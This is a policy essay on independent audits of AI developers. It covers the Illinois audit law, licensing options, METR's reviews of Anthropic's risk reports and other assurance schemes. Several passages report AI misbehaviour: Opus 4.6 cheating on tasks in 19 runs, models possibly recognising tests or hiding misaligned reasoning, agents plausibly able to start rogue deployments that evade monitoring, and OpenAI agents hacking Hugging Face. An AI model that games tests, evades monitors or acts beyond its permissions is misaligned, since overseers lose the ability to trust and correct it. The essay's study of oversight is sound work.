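| Licensing | A person or an organisation | The state allows it to do the work | The state has to recognise competence, and a strict test may leave few reviewers |

The UK government chose to start with the people who carry out assurance. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on foundations, including a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and later work towards certification or registration. It considered an official professional body premature. Auditing might come first because it is more mature than the rest of the field.

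The roadmap gives sensible reasons for delaying the other routes. Certifying a method too early could lead people to believe that experts agree on it when they don't. Certification can also be slow. A 2021 survey found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, took six months to a year on average. A method for attacking AI agents could be out of date by then. Accreditation exists but covers little of the field. When the government published the roadmap, UKAS, the national accreditation service, was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance.

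Certifying individual reviewers does more to ensure their competence than their independence. A well-qualified reviewer can work for a firm that gets half its income from one client. A professional code might help that reviewer resist a partner who wants a softer report, but only if breaking the code has consequences. Under a voluntary scheme, a reviewer who loses their certificate can keep working for any client that doesn't require one.

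Accreditation and licensing can apply to the firm, so they can include rules on fees, ownership and consulting. Licensing is the strictest because a reviewer who loses a licence has to stop the licensed work. It could also do the most damage if officials chose the wrong entry requirements. Requiring ten years of financial auditing, for example, would exclude most people who know how to attack a language model. A simple public register would exclude fewer people and help clients find reviewers, but a listing would show only that the reviewer had registered.

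DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a US federal draft that would require the government to license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire for audits. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which only directs state officials to study the feasibility and effects of such a system and does not yet create a licence for reviewers.

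### The Illinois audit law

Illinois requires audits without first creating a licence for auditors. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, had endorsed it, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later training counts towards the computing total, so a developer can't stay below the limit by splitting the work into stages. The retailer with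 the refund agent is not covered, but the developer of its rented model might be.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires a developer to:

- write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from its own internal use of models;
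- publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but the enacted text limits it to "this Section", which is Section 10. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report on Section 10 even if the developer had failed to tell the state about an incident within the required 72 hours.

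The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal or keeping of documents. The Act doesn't expressly grant access to model weights or a right to run tests, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it was necessary. The restrictions protect real secrets but could leave the auditor with little evidence to show anyone who later questioned the conclusion.

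The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act sets no cooling-off period, doesn't limit how many years the same firm may audit the developer, and doesn't expressly ban consulting work. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may fill some of these gaps, but the Act doesn't name the standards.

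The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The report must list everyone involved, and the lead auditor must sign it. The signature shows the public who is responsible for the report, but the Act's civil penalties apply to developers, not careless auditors. The state will publish a list of registered large developers, but the Act does not create a similar list of auditors.

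### Who sees the full report

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

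The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Unlike Dario Amodei's proposal, the Act doesn't explicitly forbid redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable, but its requirement that redactions be necessary should limit this.

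The auditor and the developer see the full report, and the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use plus five years. DLA Piper points out that the state has no explicit right to an unredacted copy. Even when the attorney general requests access, the Act provides for a version "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. Ordinarily, though, the officials who enforce the law will depend on the developer to judge what they need to see.

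The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Bad publicity may matter more than the penalty, so the quality of the redacted report is especially important.

### Does the audit test robustness?

The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance review. Suppose a developer's framework promises that ten specialists will attack each new model for two weeks before release. The auditor can check contracts, test logs and dates to confirm that they did, but doesn't have to attack the model or decide whether ten people were enough. If the specialists used only old attacks, the developer may still have kept its promise.

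The Act does require developers to describe how they review whether their safeguards are adequate before release. It also requires the auditor to assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. But the auditor's recommendations concern how to improve compliance, and the Act sets no minimum standard for how well a safeguard must work. A developer whose framework is as vague as many of those that Stelling and colleagues scored could therefore pass by doing very little.

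The ban on false statements could justify technical testing. If a developer publicly claims that its model reliably refuses to help build biological weapons, an auditor may struggle to judge that claim from documents alone. Running tests, or repeating some of the developer's own, could then be reasonably necessary. However, the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor could decide that it was enough to check what the developer knew when it made the claim.

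The first audits will also have a short history to examine, because the duty to follow a published framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the audit duty. An audit early that year could provide little evidence of operating effectiveness under the Illinois rules. California's law already requires large developers to publish frameworks, which should give auditors some earlier records. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the deadline.

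An Illinois report could still be useful to the refund insurer because it should contain some evidence on how the model's developer governs itself and protects its unreleased models, which the refund review had to leave out. But even very successful refund fraud would fall far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.

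Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of frontier developers. Supporters call the audit the first of its kind, but New York City already required audits of AI hiring tools. Accounts conflict on whether New York State's law required an audit. Capitol News Illinois reports that it required one independent audit when a developer became large enough to qualify, whereas DLA Piper finds no audit requirement outside Illinois.

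### Laws, pledges and proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have under the accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes problems.

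The accord is more ambitious than the Illinois law in one respect. Its controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, so an auditor who takes the wording seriously would have to test whether those controls work in practice. However, the accord creates no legal duties. Desai also criticises it for not defining who may do the assessment or what independence means. A company that hired a friendly consultant for a week could therefore claim to have kept the pledge, just as one that hired specialists for six months could.

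Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The text does not rule out later laws.

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. It combines transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, and contains the licensing plan that DLA Piper describes. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* contrasts the draft's audits and transparency rules with the government's own review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Officials have not published the process for that review. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports another proposal, the FRONTIER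 Act, and predicts that it would make independent verification a separate field and help insurers enter the market.

In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets high-level expectations for outside evaluators, including "appropriate" access to the model, but it doesn't explain what counts as appropriate in practice. A developer offering a few days of ordinary queries and an evaluator asking for the model's internals could therefore both cite the code.

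| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside review | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance with Section 10, including internal controls | A competent third party without a financial interest |
| Virginia SB 384 | Law, but it orders only a study | None yet | Officials are to study verification bodies |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Assessment of whether controls work | Undefined |
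| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Audits of large frontier developers | Federally licensed bodies |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Evaluation of models | External evaluators, with "appropriate" access |

A federal law could eventually replace part of the Illinois system. Under the Illinois Act, a developer may comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated, if that regime's audits and incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. Congress could also override state laws directly, and the new rules could be weaker.

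### Objections to outside reviews

Some critics think outside reviews achieve too little. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* says its author knows of no model that was blocked, delayed or restricted before release because of an outside evaluation. It also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof from developers to outsiders, who end up having to show that a model is dangerous.

This criticism applies to the Illinois law because a developer can release a model before the auditor has looked at it, and a bad audit doesn't stop the release. The audit can still provide evidence of a breach for which the state can seek a penalty. A review has more force when somebody's decision depends on it. For example, the refund insurer can refuse cover after a bad report or a disclaimer, so the burden of proof stays with the retailer. A regulator could similarly require a satisfactory report before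 release, although it would need enough qualified reviewers to avoid long delays.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise, but stresses how hard it is to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know. Licensing reviewers doesn't solve that problem, because even a fully independent expert will produce a poor result with a poor test.

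Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The same doubt applies to any review that the developer can end at will. If the reviewer asks for an embarrassing log and the developer cancels the next visit, the reviewer can complain publicly but can't force the developer to hand it over. A contract with a fixed term and a right to publish would help. A legal right of access would help more, and Illinois will give auditors a right of access to the materials they need.

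The charge of regulatory capture, that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, has two main versions. In one, large developers support audits because smaller rivals can't afford them. A $1 million review takes 0.2 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 10 per cent if it is $10 million. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting companies below its revenue threshold. Desai wants standards that smaller developers can afford, though her firm would gain if more of them bought reviews.

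The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They understand the technology, so excluding them would probably make the standards worse. But if they also choose the pass marks, an auditor may faithfully apply criteria that every signatory already meets. A public body could instead take their advice, publish it and set the pass marks itself. It would need its own technical staff to recognize self-serving advice, and developers and audit firms are trying to hire the same people.

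## What completed reviews found and what changed

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has produced some of the most detailed public reviews of frontier developers, using two designs. In one, the developer writes an argument that its risks are low, and METR checks it. In the other, METR chooses the questions, gathers the evidence and writes an independent assessment.

Suppose the retailer gives its insurer a ten-page argument that the refund agent will lose little money because it resists false claims and staff approve large refunds. A reviewer can check this argument fairly quickly and may well find a weak step. But if the argument leaves out staff who share the proceeds with dishonest customers, the reviewer may not think of them either. A reviewer who starts without the argument would look for every way the retailer could lose money. That takes longer and needs more access, and the reviewer could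 still miss something the retailer's engineers would have mentioned.

The first design also needs claims precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that developers make many such claims. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

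### Checking Anthropic's own arguments

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little catastrophic risk. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the danger that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

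| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Risk | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated research |
| Non-public evidence | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data, written answers, one formal interview | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal critique, survey questions, some monitoring results |
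| Did the reviewers agree that the risk was very low? | Yes | Yes, but "not negligible" | Yes, but they relied heavily on other evidence |
| Main disagreement | The model might hide simple misaligned reasoning | The tests might miss bad behaviour, and there was little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | A survey of 16 staff could not support the conclusion |

The October review shows the value of follow-up questions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to silently hide certain abilities. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. As with Google's training run, such pressure can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised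 parts of its report. METR learned of the mistake only because Anthropic looked again and told it the result.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact other employees, but it had interviewed only one before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak check on a whole company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and says auditors "need access to people, primarily".

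In the March review, Anthropic's private answers to METR reduced some doubts and raised others. The company said that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 per cent of them. Staff had done a basic check of the missed environments and found them no more worrying than the rest, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in one of its experiments, which made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the other experiments.

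In March, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether the company's tests would catch misbehaviour. One concern was that the model might recognise them as tests. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. It suspected that Anthropic had missed other similar behaviour.

METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a reviewer deciding whether a developer should release a model won't have evidence of this kind.

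### Why 16 survey responses were not enough

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's section on automated research but found that the section did not adequately support it. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own, so the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

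Three of the 16 participants first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted all five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR had several other objections:

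- The lowest risk that staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them expected it.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. This could have put pressure on them to change their minds, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.
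- The survey's introduction told staff that it was a main input for ruling the danger in or out. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low estimates.
- METR's earlier trials with software developers made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

The argument also had a gap that a better survey would not have filled. A model that can't fully replace a researcher might still speed up research dramatically. For example, AI systems could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. METR thought this could create the same dangers, so ruling out full automation was not enough to show that the risk was low.

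METR still agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Readers need both findings because, if a future model is more capable and nobody outside the company has used it, the argument will have to support the conclusion without such evidence.

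### What Anthropic revised

These reviews most clearly affected Anthropic's reports. During the October review, the number of issues METR listed fell from 23 to 12, although some of the 12 were new. The March revision led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. In May, METR expected Anthropic to make corrections explaining that one person had not answered the key question and describing the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the survey had.

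These corrections would make Anthropic's February report more accurate without adding any evidence about the model. The survey would still have only 16 participants and the same 50 per cent cut-off in its answers. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent, but those changes could only be made in a later survey.

In March and May, METR published one review of Anthropic's original report and another that accounted for actual or expected changes. METR recommends starting with the review of the original, as it explains for the March report. A review of the corrected version alone would make Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was.

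In both cases, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, though METR could say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the few changes METR made to protect confidential information did not affect its major conclusions. Still, because Anthropic could have blocked publication, readers can't assume that a harsher review would have been published.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

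METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is an example of the second design. METR chose to examine whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones, and drew on system cards and other published work.

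METR organised the evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. "Plausibly" here means that METR could not rule this out, and is not an estimate of how often it might happen. METR also expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining such deployments in the following months, so the finding could soon be out of date.

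The companies could decide what non-public information about them appeared, but they could not veto the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits. This gave METR more editorial independence than its earlier reviews, but it acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", for several reasons:

- A company could leave without METR announcing it, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies took part, but not whether a fifth started and withdrew.
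- METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a business choosing between the four developers will find little help in the report.

The report covers only agents inside these companies, so it does not assess customer misuse or model theft. METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the rules. An outside reviewer can therefore choose what to investigate and still soften some of its findings to keep its access.

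### Whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

By October 2026, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a review under the older terms, in which the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report from August and Anthropic could veto publication.

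METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

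METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear answers. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 times, which would be a barely noticeable increase, to 2.9 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, and the benchmarks' link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

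METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but considered this figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If progress has doubled and the causes simply add together, the rate of progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing subjects, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had much deeper access in the later study than in the March review, but the passages redacted from the March review had little influence on METR's conclusions.

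METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They also know that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the METR team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

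News coverage can omit further detail. The story summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

### What the August report left out

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible.

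The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had used it to define a warning threshold. The company's July policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). To meet the threshold, Anthropic has to observe or expect that speed, and AI has to be a plausible cause.

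METR used one indicator in the private report to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public wording was literally defensible but too reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

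In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's assessment and the July policy, though she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

It is hard to tell whether the May review influenced the July policy. METR had objected that Anthropic was looking only for full automation, and the July policy's new threshold measures acceleration instead. The change fits METR's objection, but Anthropic's staff could have seen the same problem themselves.

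### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the rate at which the software selects people in that group, divided by the highest rate for any group. If the software selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. When the software gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

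The ratio can reveal a large disparity, but it is a narrow test. Software that chose people at random would score close to 1 for every group but be useless for finding good candidates. The required audit does not cover age or disability. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, though other discrimination laws might apply.

The law has also produced few public audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had a report they could find.

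The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that recruiters' own judgement kept their software outside the legal definition. The researchers used the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish lawful silence from a violation. To do so, someone would have to see inside the company which tools recruiters use and how much weight they give the scores.

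The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Candidates seldom know why they were rejected, so few are in a position to complain. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline also went to the wrong place.

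The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These would need investigation to confirm, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were far too superficial to identify which companies should have had an audit, which would weaken the audit requirement.

### Testing live applications in Singapore

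Singapore began with a voluntary scheme, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran in 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications, not just the language models inside them. One application was a hospital tool that summarised medical reports.

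Deciding what to test was one of the main difficulties. General benchmarks for a language model were often of little use because the risks depended on what the application did and who used it. An invented sentence is a nuisance in a marketing email but could be dangerous in a medical summary, so testers needed help from people who understood the work each application was used for.

Also, companies often had few realistic examples of unusual cases or attacks to test with, so the testers had to create them. The retailer would probably face the same problem, because it has plenty of ordinary complaints about broken lamps but few confirmed examples of clever fraud.

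The pilot also found that testing final outputs may not be enough. The refund agent might correctly refuse a claim, but only because it looked up the wrong customer's order. A tester would count that refusal as a success unless they could see each step. In many projects, testers used another language model to grade answers because people could not read them all. The organisers recommended this only with careful design and human checks.

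In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and extended it to AI agents and risks such as prompt injection and data leaks. This should provide more examples of how to test applications. But the pilot did not compare tested applications with similar untested ones, so it can't show whether the testing reduced harm. The participants also volunteered, and a company that suspects its system is unsafe has less reason to volunteer.

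### Do developers act on the findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looks for public evidence that developers act on outside evaluations. The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

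The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings that came from tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. They narrowed it again to the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings (86 per cent) and found one for the other 25.

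| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports examined | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a possible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings of significant risk | 179 |
| With a specific, documented company response | 25 |
| Without one | 154 |

The study measures what companies disclosed, so the true response rate could be much higher. A developer may fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or include the fix in a larger update without mentioning the evaluator. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, the overall response rate would be 57 per cent instead of 14. Some developers may also have known about a problem and started fixing it before the outside report appeared.

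A company can document a response without fixing the problem. For example, it can announce a new filter that an attacker gets past the following week. The Belfer Center also found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

If an evaluator finds a serious weakness and the developer says nothing, a business that uses the model has to make decisions about it without knowing whether the weakness has been fixed. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules for access, responses, repairs and follow-up checks. A simple version of these rules for the refund agent would give the retailer 30 days to reply to each serious finding, and the reviewer would then retest the fix.

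### What would show that reviews reduce harm

To credit a review with preventing harm, someone has to show that it found a problem the company would otherwise have missed or left alone, that the company fixed it, and that the fix prevented losses. For the gift-card weakness in the refund agent, for example, the reviewer can record when the retailer learned of it, retest the £200 cap after the repair, and check later payment logs for orders that exceeded it. If an engineer's ticket had already described the problem, the review deserves less credit.

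A trial would be more convincing. An insurer could randomly assign its clients to be reviewed this year or next year, then compare the two groups' losses before the second group is reviewed. Comparing companies that chose to be reviewed with those that didn't would be misleading, because careful companies may be both more willing to hire a reviewer and less likely to lose money.

Such a trial would need many companies. Suppose 10 per cent of unreviewed retailers suffer a serious AI-related loss each year, and a review cuts this to 5 per cent. The insurer would need about 435 retailers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A trial of this size might be possible for common products such as customer-service agents, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the catastrophes their reviewers worry about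 are too rare for a trial to measure.

For those developers, researchers will have to rely on less direct evidence. They can plant known faults and measure how many a reviewer finds, or have a second reviewer repeat part of the work without seeing the first report. They can also check whether serious findings lead to repairs that survive a new attack. None of these methods measures how many catastrophes a review prevents, but a reviewer who misses most planted faults is unlikely to prevent many.

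A similar study in New York City could compare hiring at employers covered and not covered by its law, before and after July 2023, but the city lacked the necessary reliable records of who used which software. The study by Wright and colleagues and the Comptroller's audit therefore show problems with compliance and enforcement but don't show whether the audits required by the law made hiring fairer. The small trials by Kim and colleagues don't show this either, because they didn't measure later harm.

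### Why published cases are a biased sample

Published reviews are a poor guide to reviews in general, because companies often decide whether an outside review happens and whether it is published. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about current risk in the October, March and May reviews and in its review of the August section on automated research. This may be because the risk was low, but a company that expected a damning review could also decline to commission one or not write the argument that METR would review.

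If a reviewer finds a serious error in a draft and the company corrects it before publication, the final report may contain little sign that the review made a difference, which can make effective reviewers look unnecessary. METR's separate reviews of the original and revised versions preserve this evidence, which is lost when a firm publishes only its final conclusion.

Other reviews took place because something went badly wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over multiple days. The published cases therefore include both unusually cooperative companies and unusually visible failures. These biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

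The Belfer Center's sample has a similar problem. Evaluators who find nothing may not publish, and those bound by confidentiality agreements may not be allowed to. Developers may also respond differently to private findings, for instance by fixing a weakness before anyone else learns of it.

Medical researchers reduce this kind of bias by registering clinical trials before they know the results. AI reviewers could do the same by recording each review's client, scope and start date in a public register. Readers would not know what an unpublished review had found, but they could see that it had begun and ask the company what happened to it.
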